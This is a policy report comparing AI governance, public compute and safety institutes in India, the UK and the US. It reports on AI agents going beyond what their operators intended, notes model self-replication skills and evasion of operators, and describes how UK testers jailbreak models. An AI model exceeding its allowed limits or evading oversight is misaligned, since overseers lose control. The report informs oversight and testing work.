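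An AI Governance Group of officials and regulators would coordinate policy across ministries, with the government's Principal Scientific Adviser as its suggested chair. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had already announced, would test systems, assess risks and draft standards. Existing regulators such as the Reserve Bank would handle enforcement, because the drafting committee wanted India to regulate the uses of AI in each sector rather than the underlying technology.

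The action plan sorts tasks into short, medium and long term but sets no dates. The government would first create the new bodies, work out an Indian method of classifying AI risks, look for gaps in the law and publish a circular listing the rules that already apply to AI. Common standards, amendments to existing laws and a working database of AI incidents would follow, and new laws would come last.

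The incident database would collect reports of harm from AI, such as injuries, violations of rights or breakdowns of critical infrastructure. Regulators and other authorised bodies would run local databases in a common format, and a national system would draw on all of them. Companies would report their own incidents confidentially and without risking a penalty. This should bring in more reports than a system that punishes firms for reporting, but a company that doesn't report would face no consequences. A law could make reporting compulsory and still protect companies that report promptly.

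The committee favours a graded system of liability, in which a company's responsibility depends on its role, the level of risk and how careful it was. For example, if a bank wrongly refuses loans because of a scoring tool that a startup built on another company's foundation model, all three companies may have contributed to the mistake. A graded system would divide responsibility among them, but the committee did not work out how. It wants to amend the Information Technology Act of 2000, which puts telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes in a single category of "intermediaries" and has no clear place for chatbots.

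### How much of this anyone can enforce

The guidelines are a committee's recommendations, so they create no legal duties of their own. The table shows where the main recommendations fall on the scale from published principle to actively enforced statute.

| Recommendation | Where it stands | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the seven principles | Published principle | A law or regulator that turns them into specific duties |
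| Publish transparency reports, certify compliance, allow audits | Published principle, or a voluntary agreement for companies that sign one | A regulator's order in each sector |
| Report AI incidents | Published principle | A reporting duty in law, like the one for cybersecurity incidents |
| Keep humans in control in critical sectors | Published principle | Rules from the regulator of each sector |
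| Share liability according to role, risk and care | Published principle | An amendment to the Information Technology Act |
| Obey existing law | Statute | Nothing more, though enforcement varies from law to law |

The committee recommends that India "require" human oversight and "mandate" complaints procedures, but only a legislature or regulator can impose these requirements. It also advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, which makes them less likely to use their existing powers.

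Voluntary measures could become compulsory as the industry matures, and regulators would then enforce them. The committee set no test for when this should happen. It could have named a date, a number of serious incidents or a level of AI capability at which regulators would have to reconsider. Without such a test, companies have little reason to prepare for binding rules, and officials can always decide that the industry isn't mature yet.

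To encourage companies to comply in the meantime, the committee suggests government certificates, technical help, access to regulatory sandboxes (trials under relaxed rules) and venture capital for responsible firms. Its examples don't include subsidised GPUs, which it recommends elsewhere to help small businesses adopt AI, without tying them to safety. The omission looks like a missed opportunity, because the government was already paying for chips that AI developers wanted.

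### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, at an event where he also presented the first subsidised GPUs. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would follow a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects. The IndiaAI Mission would host it under its Safe and Trusted AI pillar, and its research would use Indian data and reflect the country's languages and social conditions.

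Six weeks earlier, the opposition MP Derek O'Brien had asked whether the institute would be an adviser or a regulator, and how the government would choose its members. MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the official reply, answers neither question. Most of it describes the IndiaAI Mission's other work. It mentions only that the government had consulted companies, academics and others about the institute's scope and how it should operate. The guidelines later settled the first question in effect by giving the institute research and advisory tasks and leaving enforcement to regulators.

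Neither the announcement nor the guidelines mention the institute's staff numbers, a separate budget, a founding law or a right to examine any developer's model. The guidelines list testing among the institute's proposed tasks, but report no results. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary published by the government's press office more than a year after the announcement, includes the institute among the new bodies that the guidelines recommend establishing. But it later calls for "adequate resources" for the institute, as if it already existed.

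*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a March 2026 report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, records MeitY's evidence that the government "has announced the establishment" of an institute. That evidence probably dates from early 2025, because it describes the public comments on the draft guidelines as still under review, so it is a poor guide to the institute's condition a year later.

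Judging by the official record, the institute looks more like a name for a research programme than a working test laboratory, though it may have done work that the government hasn't publicised. An article published in October 2026 still urged India to set up an AI safety institute, which suggests that the existing one had made little impression.

Money is an obvious constraint. MeitY has budgeted ₹20.46 crore (about $2.3 million) for the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, or 0.2% of the Mission's outlay. Sarvam's reported GPU bill was twelve times as large. The pillar's budget has to cover both the institute and research projects, eight of which MeitY selected from more than 2,000 responses to its first call. Even if those eight received the whole budget, they would average only about ₹2.6 crore each. Safety also seems to rank low in the government's wider plans. Takshashila's *India AI Mission*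 (2026) counted eleven mentions of AI in the latest budget speech, all of them about using it.

The projects are reasonable choices for India. One team is working on bias in healthcare systems, another on tools for assessing whether AI models are fair, and a third on making models "unlearn" parts of their training. A second call covered deepfake detection, watermarks and stress testing. Judging by their titles, none of the first eight projects tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, the kind of danger the British institute was set up to study.

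India could improve the institute cheaply by giving it some of the Mission's GPUs, about 20,000 of which appear to be unused. The committee points out that safety evaluations need computing power, and a few hundred of these GPUs would let the institute test every openly published Indian model without asking developers for permission. The institute would still have to pay skilled staff, and to test private models it would need the developers' cooperation or a law requiring it.

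The committee also wants the institute to represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes, which India has not joined. Membership would give Indian researchers access to shared testing methods, but the institute would have a stronger case for joining if it had published some evaluations of its own.

### What already binds

Indian law covers much of the harm that people can do with AI. These are the main rules that apply across the economy.

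| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act, section 66D | No cheating by impersonation, which includes deepfakes | Police and criminal courts | Up to three years in prison and a fine |
| Information Technology Rules, as amended in February 2026 | Platforms remove flagged synthetic content within three hours | MeitY and the courts | Loss of legal immunity for users' content |
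| Cybersecurity directions of 2022 | Organisations report incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days | CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, and the courts | Up to a year in prison, a fine or both |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Companies obtain consent for most uses of personal data and keep the data secure | Data Protection Board | Fines of up to ₹250 crore |
| Consumer Protection Act | No misleading claims about an AI product | Central Consumer Protection Authority | Corrective advertising or a penalty |

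Sector regulators add their own rules. The Reserve Bank, for example, requires transparency and consent when lenders make automated decisions, and the securities regulator's cybersecurity framework also covers trading algorithms.

India's most direct controls on AI are the 2026 duties on synthetic media. As The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) explains, they cover images, audio and video that AI has created or altered to look real, but exempt routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms such as Instagram and X must remove synthetic content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. The government has since proposed that synthetic video carry a clear label for its entire length.

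The sanction for ignoring these duties is indirect. A platform that does so can lose its protection under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which normally shields it from liability for what its users post. It could then face prosecution or lawsuits over that content, a serious threat to a company that hosts millions of posts a day. This also gives the company a reason to delete lawful satire along with harmful fakes, because three hours leaves little time to check a post and removing it is safer than defending it.

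Section 79 gives immunity to companies that pass on other people's material without choosing or changing it, but a chatbot composes its own answers. The committee thought the immunity would not apply to many such systems. If courts agree, someone defamed by a chatbot could sue its developer under existing law, a stronger remedy than anything in the voluntary measures.

Data-protection law has the largest fines but has been slow to take effect. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, but the government did not issue the detailed rules until November 2025, later in the same month as the guidelines. The rules gave companies eighteen months before most duties apply, so nobody can be fined for most breaches until May 2027. It is also unclear how far developers may train models on personal data that is already public, an issue the committee left for further review.

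Existing law is weakest on the dangers that safety institutes study. The committee lists loss of control over AI systems and threats to national security among the main risks. Its annex matching harms to statutes covers deepfakes, misleading advertisements, copyright, market manipulation and discrimination in hiring, but has no entry for loss of control. The laws in the annex mostly apply after someone has misused data, misled a customer or published a fake, and none lets an official test a powerful model before its release.

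### Should the rules be voluntary?

The committee's main argument for voluntary measures is that they can change as quickly as the technology. Officials can revise a code of practice when a new risk appears, without a vote in parliament. The slow start of the data-protection law supports this argument. However, binding rules can also be quick to make. The government introduced the three-hour takedown duty by amending rules under an Act that was already 25 years old. A short AI law could likewise set basic duties and let a regulator update the technical details.

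The committee also wants to spare a young industry from burdensome regulation. Compliance is expensive for a startup with ten employees, while a large foreign competitor can afford lawyers. This is a good reason to exempt small firms from the heaviest duties, or to apply those duties only to the most capable models, but not to exempt large firms.

A third argument is that voluntary measures will show which rules work, so that India can later write better laws. Learning from experience before legislating is sensible, but it requires evidence. The incident database would collect most of that evidence, and the action plan schedules it only for the medium term. Even then, voluntary reports will come mainly from conscientious companies, so the government will learn least about the firms that most need regulating.

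Critics of voluntary rules expect weak compliance, because safety work costs money and a company that skips it can release its product sooner. The committee accepts that voluntary frameworks have no legal force, and hopes that reputation, competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings will put pressure on companies instead. Such pressure can work on a well-known brand but is much weaker against a firm the public doesn't know, even if banks use that firm's software to reject loan applications.

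India's experience with synthetic media also suggests that advice has limits. In March 2024 MeitY advised platforms to label AI-generated content, according to its evidence to the Standing Committee. Less than two years later it wrote duties on synthetic content into binding rules, presumably because officials were not satisfied with the response to the advisory.

Another objection is that nobody has the job of investigating. Supporters of the current approach can answer that India has capable regulators for banking, insurance, telecoms and securities, who understand their own fields better than a new AI agency would. That answer works well for a trading algorithm, but less well for a general-purpose model that a hospital, a bank and a school may all use. Responsibility for a defect in that model would be split among several regulators, with none covering all of it. The proposed AI Governance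 Group could bring the regulators together, but one of them would still need the power to demand documents from the developer.

Finally, people harmed by an AI system may have no practical remedy. The guidelines call for complaints procedures that are easy to find, available in several languages and reasonably prompt, but the company that caused the harm would run them, and only a court could overrule its decisions. For discrimination by a hiring tool, the committee cites existing laws on disability, transgender people, wages and caste, but none of these generally bans discrimination by private employers. Even an applicant with a valid claim would struggle to prove that software was the reason for the rejection.

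Voluntary measures seem adequate for most small companies that build ordinary applications, since other laws and regulators already cover much of their work. They are poorly suited to the largest general-purpose models. A short law could give the Safety Institute access to those models, require companies to report serious incidents and name a regulator that can act on the institute's findings. It would apply to only a few companies, so it would largely avoid the burden on startups that worries the committee.

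### The turn towards a law

When the guidelines came out, the committee saw no need for a separate AI law, given the risks as it then understood them. The government repeated this position to the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025, saying that existing laws and sector regulators were enough at that stage (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

By June 2026 Vaishnaw was saying that India might need a new legal framework because its information technology law was much older than modern AI. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, went further, saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He had written the foreword to the guidelines eight months earlier. The Pioneer reported that he thought existing law had coped with the first problems, such as deepfakes, but might no longer be enough. He said his ministry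 could draft a bill, but he could not say when one would come out.

The government also formed an inter-ministerial group on AI, the AIGEG, during the year. Such a group can help ministries coordinate, but a new law would still have to specify which authority can act against a company.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said safety would be its most important subject, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists its other themes as a "human-first" approach, skills, inclusion and limits on harm. The consultation paper would lay the foundation for a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Indian officials use this term for building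 legal requirements into technology, for example software that releases personal data only when it detects a valid record of consent.

Techno-legal tools work best when a rule is precise enough for a computer to check. A program can check whether a video carries a watermark, but not easily whether a company took reasonable care before releasing a model. Vaishnaw also said that industry would have to take the main responsibility for AI's risks. The eventual law could therefore be fairly light, with technical standards that companies apply to themselves.

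On 23 October he told a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI now justified a law. He promised the paper "in the coming weeks" but gave no date and did not explain why the government had changed its mind. He also called on the countries with the most advanced AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

The deadline passed in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement can explain only the latest part of the delay, because the paper was already about four weeks overdue, though a ministry may well want to reconsider its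 proposals after such news. Advanced models will keep developing, so a government that waits for a pause in developments may never publish.

Even if the government published the paper promptly, India would still be a long way from a binding law. The guidelines took ten months to go from public draft to final text, and the data-protection law waited 27 months for its rules after parliament passed it. If the paper came out in January 2027 and both steps took the same time for an AI law, its rules would arrive in early 2030, even if parliament passed the bill immediately. Amending the Information Technology Rules again would be much faster, but an amendment could only impose duties that the existing Act allows.

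Procurement rules might bind some companies before an AI law does. The government plans to let only approved firms bid for its AI work, and it can attach conditions to its contracts. A firm that broke them could lose its approval and the income from government work, which is a more immediate threat than anything in the guidelines.

The effect on safety will depend on the criteria for approval. If officials look mainly at turnover and past contracts, the list will shut out startups without making products safer. If they require a risk assessment, an incident-reporting procedure and an independent test, these measures, now voluntary, will become conditions of selling to the state. Running the tests would give the Safety Institute a clear job and the government a reason to fund it properly. Companies that sell only to private customers could still ignore the list.

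## United Kingdom: state-owned AI supercomputers and a safety institute that cannot demand access

Britain subsidises compute by buying supercomputers and giving researchers free time on them. It also has the oldest AI safety institute, which tests many of the world's most advanced models before release if their developers agree. Labour promised in 2024 to impose legal requirements on those developers, but its government had not done so by early December 2026.

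### The AI Research Resource

The publicly funded supercomputers for AI research form the AI Research Resource. By far the largest is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with a general-purpose processor. It cost the state £225 million, or about £41,000 per chip, including the equipment around the chips. Dawn, an earlier machine at the University of Cambridge, has just over 1,000 Intel GPUs. Software written for Nvidia chips often needs changes before it runs well on Intel's, so researchers can't always switch to whichever machine has free time.

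UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, handles most applications for time on the supercomputers. University researchers and public research bodies can apply, as can small companies under some calls. Teams that want to try out an idea can get small blocks of time through a quick route, while larger projects compete in calls where reviewers compare their merits. Successful applicants pay nothing, but they have to report how they used the time and what came of it. These reports account for public money and are not safety tests.

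Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran constantly. India's subsidised users would consume more than that if the leaked figure of 7,418 GPUs in use is right, although many of India's chips are weaker.

The government wants to expand the Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, from about 21 "AI exaflops" to 420. An AI exaflop is a billion billion operations a second at the low numerical precision that AI work can tolerate. Isambard-AI provides almost all of the initial 21. In January 2026 ministers announced a £36 million machine for Cambridge, with AMD chips and six times the power of Dawn, to open that spring. Even with it, installed capacity in late 2026 is probably below a tenth of the target.

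The science department, DSIT (2026), reports in its 2025-26 accounts that it has committed £1 billion to the expansion. Isambard-AI cost nearly £11 million per exaflop. For £1 billion to buy the remaining 399 exaflops, the price must fall by more than three-quarters, to about £2.5 million per exaflop. This is possible because newer chips do far more low-precision operations for the money, but the government doesn't control chip prices. The exaflop target may also encourage officials to pick whichever chips provide the most exaflops per pound, even if they suit fewer researchers.

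It is harder to establish how much of the capacity people use. DSIT judges its performance by twelve indicators, including 4G coverage and the number of new billion-dollar startups, but none measures the use of public compute. Annual figures for the hours available, awarded and used on each machine would show whether the next £1 billion should go on chips or on people to help researchers use them.

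### The Edinburgh supercomputer

A British government announcement does not guarantee that a supercomputer will be funded. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh for the country's first exascale supercomputer, one able to do a billion billion high-precision calculations a second, and put the cost at £800 million. Labour won the election in July 2024 and within a month dropped the project, along with £500 million for the Research Resource, arguing that the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent about £31 million on a building for the machine.

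In June 2025 the same Labour government revived the project with up to £750 million. Its £1 billion for the Research Resource likewise partly replaces money it had withdrawn a year earlier.

Isambard-AI went ahead throughout because it was already funded and under construction. A site and a ministerial promise had not been enough to protect the Edinburgh project. The twentyfold target also has to survive an election, due by 2029, so its most reliable parts will be those for which the government has signed contracts by then.

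### The AI Security Institute's money and staff

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three companies it tests: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them.

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and says its funding is £66 million a year. DSIT's longer-term research budget includes £240 million for it, or £60 million a year if that covers the four years from 2026-27. In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million, partly so that the institute could develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). By comparison, India's safety budget is about $2.3 million over five years.

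Its staff also have priority access to the Research Resource and the exascale programme, which the institute values at more than £1.5 billion. That figure is the cost of all the compute it can draw on, and its own share is presumably a small fraction. Priority still matters because the institute may have only a few days or weeks to run a test before a release. The access also lets it run large experiments without renting machines from the companies it examines.

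### How a pre-deployment test works

DSIT reports agreements with the major frontier developers on access to their models for testing. Testers may receive a version with some safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to answer a question about making a pathogen may still be able to answer it.

The testers then measure what the model can do by asking it expert questions, for example on chemistry and biology, and setting it longer tasks in which it works as an agent, using software tools to break into a simulated network. They compare its scores with those of earlier models and human experts to see whether it adds a new danger. Much of this work runs on Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which several other national institutes have adopted.

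Separately, specialists attack the safeguards, looking for a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that the model gives help it should refuse. The institute needs both results because the action a dangerous ability calls for depends on how strong the safeguard is.

The testers report to the developer. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described their job as assessing safeguards and suggesting ways to reduce the risks. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says findings also go to national security officials and foreign partners. The company decides what to fix and when to release the model.

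The AI Security Institute has published some evaluations of single models, including one of OpenAI's o1 conducted with its American counterpart in December 2024. Its broadest publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, combines results from many systems. It found that the success rate on tests of self-replication skills, which a model would need to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests measured separate skills under controlled conditions, so the higher figure doesn't mean that a model could escape 60% of the time.

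The findings on safeguards were more encouraging. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. Still, the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Trends like these help ministers plan, but someone choosing a model for a hospital needs to know each product's weaknesses.

### What the tests have changed

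According to DSIT, the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of March 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic disclosed that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. These are good results for a body that cannot order companies to do anything. The companies also had a commercial reason to want them, because a flaw reported privately does a company much less damage than one exploited by a criminal.

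But the companies chose which changes to disclose. The official totals count models and flaws, but don't show how many flaws the developers fixed before release, how many they left, or whether any test delayed a launch. A delayed launch would be the strongest evidence of influence, because delays cost a company money. The institute could publish a yearly count of recommendations made, accepted and rejected without revealing how any attack works.

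The institute has also had trouble with its own experiments. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs in September that the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the organisations that had reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. Testing dangerous abilities is itself somewhat risky, so the institute's containment needs outside inspection as much as the companies' does.

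Parliament has struggled to provide that scrutiny. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed until September. The institute needs close oversight even though it has no legal powers, because it handles companies' secrets and shapes the advice ministers receive.

### When developers say no

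In May 2024, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs saw this as a breach of what the companies had agreed at Bletchley Park six months earlier and wanted the next government to name the developers responsible.

Relations later improved. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Three months later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

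The 17-day interruption at the White House's request came soon afterwards. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. American officials wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is understandable, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in American networks. But holding models back means British testers get them after American ones, and a developer in a hurry may release a model before the British have tested it.

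The White House then reversed its position (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), and on 12 October the British government confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. The same thing could happen with the next model.

### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Once Labour was in office, the government agreed that AI-specific legislation was necessary and promised to consult on it "shortly", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also planned to establish the institute in law.

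The draft that journalists described was modest. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, it would have made companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and moved the safety institute to arm's length from ministers. The first change would probably have turned the testing promises from Bletchley into legal duties. The second would have made the safety institute more independent, but not a regulator, since the stated purpose of putting it on a statutory footing was to strengthen voluntary collaboration.

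The bill did not follow, and by April 2026 Narayan was telling parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of ...", so that a medical regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine. When an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, a minister pointed to existing point-of-use rules and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither those rules nor the new powers give officials access to unreleased models.

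Fear of harming the economy explains part of the delay. In a Lords debate in June, one peer said the government worried about growth and pointed to Europe as a warning, yet was willing to legislate across whole sectors on cybersecurity (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body (Woollacott, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left the manifesto promise open but did not commit ministers to a date.

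### *Guardrails for growth*

Byrne's committee began its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies worked with the institute (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. It praises the institute but finds ten gaps around it.

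| Gap identified by the committee | What can happen as a result |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Each developer decides for itself how much danger is too much |
| No statutory power to obtain models | The institute tests a new model only if its developer agrees |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A company can advertise a safety result that no outsider has checked |
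| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | A company can put a powerful model to work on its own systems before anyone outside has tested it |
| No duty to produce safety evidence before release | Customers become the first to discover a serious fault |
| No mandatory incident reporting | A developer can keep quiet when an agent escapes from a test |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Testers find a danger and the company releases the model anyway |
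| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | A developer publishes a model's weights, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Inadequate liability and redress | An injured person cannot establish which company has to pay |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | An employee who knows of a danger stays silent to keep a job |

Filling only some of these gaps would achieve little. If officials had access but no power to halt a release, they would know about a danger but be unable to keep it from reaching the public. If they could halt releases without agreed thresholds, companies would not know what might trigger a halt, and courts would have little basis for reviewing the decision.

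Current testing is least able to cover developers' internal use of their models. A developer's staff may have used a model for months to write code and run experiments before a pre-deployment test starts. If the model is prone to evading its operators, the danger begins with this internal use. An access law that applied only to products on sale would not cover this period.

To fill the gaps, the committee recommends combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The general duty would resemble British workplace safety law, which requires employers to deal with hazards even if no regulation lists them. That suits a technology whose dangers keep changing, but it gives companies less certainty than detailed rules would. A regulator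 would also have to judge which precautions were reasonable.

The committee proposes that this regulator be separate from the institute. The institute would supply the scientific evidence, and the regulator would give orders and be accountable for them. Ministers don't have to accept the committee's proposals. They normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal response should arrive by mid-January 2027.

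### What the government has offered

On 12 October, before the committee reported, ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would look at ways to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. They also promised to prepare for emergencies involving AI agents and to support AI verification, the technology for checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system.

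The likely vehicle is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. It would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, bring data centres under its rules and raise fines. If it passes, these rules will be binding and enforceable, but they will apply mainly to organisations that attackers might target, such as hospitals and power companies, and would do little about a developer that refuses to submit a model. Ministers are considering whether to cover loss of control, meaning AI systems that evade human oversight, but had not settled the details in October.

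On 29 November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. In a passage that Burnham read to MPs the next day, they wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed that they were highly uncertain about this. He published the letter that afternoon, which suggests that the government was not trying to play down the risk.

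His reply at the hearing set out four principles, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside their laboratories. AI should do good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

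The principles overlap with the committee's findings on incident reporting and verification, but leave out a legal right to test models and a power to stop a release. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Companies remain free to decline. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, and asked whether the laboratories would accept the principles. Burnham answered that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

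Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. International agreement would help a good deal, since most frontier developers are outside British jurisdiction. But a compact would bind companies only if national laws backed it, and Britain would negotiate from a stronger position if it had already passed such a law.

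### Would legal powers cost the institute its access?

The case against giving the institute legal powers is that companies currently share more than a law could easily demand. A statute can require a developer to hand over a model, but it is much harder to make its engineers explain how the model behaves, provide a version without safeguards or mention a worrying result that the testers didn't know to ask about. If testers could impose fines, companies would send lawyers to meetings and disclose only what the law required. The institute also recruits from AI companies, and some researchers might not want to become inspectors.

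This is a serious concern, but the record since 2024 suggests that it overstates how secure the institute's existing access is. Some companies held back models even when the institute had no powers, so avoiding legislation has not guaranteed cooperation. If companies cooperate partly to avoid stricter law, as Araujo and colleagues argued, each year without a bill weakens their reason to cooperate.

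The institute could also keep its advisory role while another body held the powers. British aviation works this way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can obtain wreckage and flight data by law, but its purpose is to learn why accidents happen, and a separate authority regulates the airlines. Pilots and manufacturers still talk to the investigators. An AI law could similarly protect what engineers tell the institute in confidence and give it a right to examine models, while the committee's proposed regulator decided on releases.

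Separation wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because developers would know that a damaging test result might still reach the regulator. The law would have to specify which findings the institute passes on. A sensible threshold would be evidence of severe danger that the company has failed to address by a deadline. The institute and the company would continue to discuss ordinary flaws in private, which already leads to fixes.

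A harder objection to answer is that Britain might struggle to enforce a right of access against American companies. If it had had this right in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a legal demand from London and a contrary request from the White House, and they would probably have given more weight to their home government. Britain's main leverage would be to forbid companies to offer untested models to British customers. A company might then launch late in Britain or not at all, which would deprive British users of a useful product and leave the model just as dangerous elsewhere. Britain could more easily enforce the right against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

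Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access to models. It could maintain Inspect as a common standard, help set requirements for private testing firms and research ways of tracing what AI agents do. This work would keep the institute useful during another dispute with Washington, and the software and standards would also help other countries. But it can't replace tests of unreleased models, because if testers find a danger after a company has published a model's weights, it is too late to prevent the release.

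A narrow law therefore seems worth the risk that companies might cooperate less. It could apply only to the few companies building the most advanced models, require them to give the institute enough time to test each major model before they sell it in Britain, and let a separate regulator delay a release if testers find a severe danger. Companies that already cooperate would have to change little, but a company that refused would have to explain itself to the regulator, which could keep its product off the British market.

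## United States: a shared research resource, voluntary federal testing and California's law

Most leading AI developers are American, but no federal law requires them to submit a model for testing. The federal government gives researchers compute, mostly donated by agencies and companies. It also asks developers to show it their most capable models under a framework it keeps secret. California has imposed legal duties on the same developers through an act that also includes plans for a public computing cluster.

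### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, datasets and AI models that other organisations own. In January 2023, a task force that Congress had created to design the resource asked for $2.6 billion over six years. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, began a much smaller pilot on President Biden's orders.

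Federal agencies and university centres supplied time on existing supercomputers. Nvidia pledged $30 million in cloud computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. At $3 per GPU-hour, Microsoft's credits would buy 6.7 million GPU-hours, about a seventh of what Britain's Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Donations cost taxpayers little, but the donors decide what to give and when to stop. They also benefit when researchers learn to use their products.

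Researchers apply with a short proposal that describes the project, the machine it needs and the team's ability to use it. Reviewers judge the proposals and match successful projects to a suitable resource. Teams that are just starting can apply for smaller, quicker awards, and teaching has separate awards. The first call favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI, which steers compute towards safety research but does not require any model to pass a test.

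NSF approved 35 projects in the first round, in May 2024, and had supported more than 400 research teams by the summer of 2025. That total excludes the applicants NSF turned away, so it doesn't measure how much good research went without compute. If NSF also published the number of applications and the GPU-hours requested, Congress could better judge how large a permanent resource should be.

The resource has a weak legal basis because no statute establishes it. Its supporters in Congress have been trying to pass one, the CREATE AI Act, since 2023. In the meantime, NSF runs the resource under its general powers and pays for it from its research budget. This arrangement let the pilot survive when President Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, since NSF does not need a presidential order to fund research.

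Trump's AI plan of July 2025 supported the resource, and NSF then offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. That would pay for staff and coordination but leave little for chips. His administration had proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half, but Congress refused. Because the resource depends on NSF's budget and corporate donations, it could shrink quickly without a vote to close it.

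### A small testing centre with two new names

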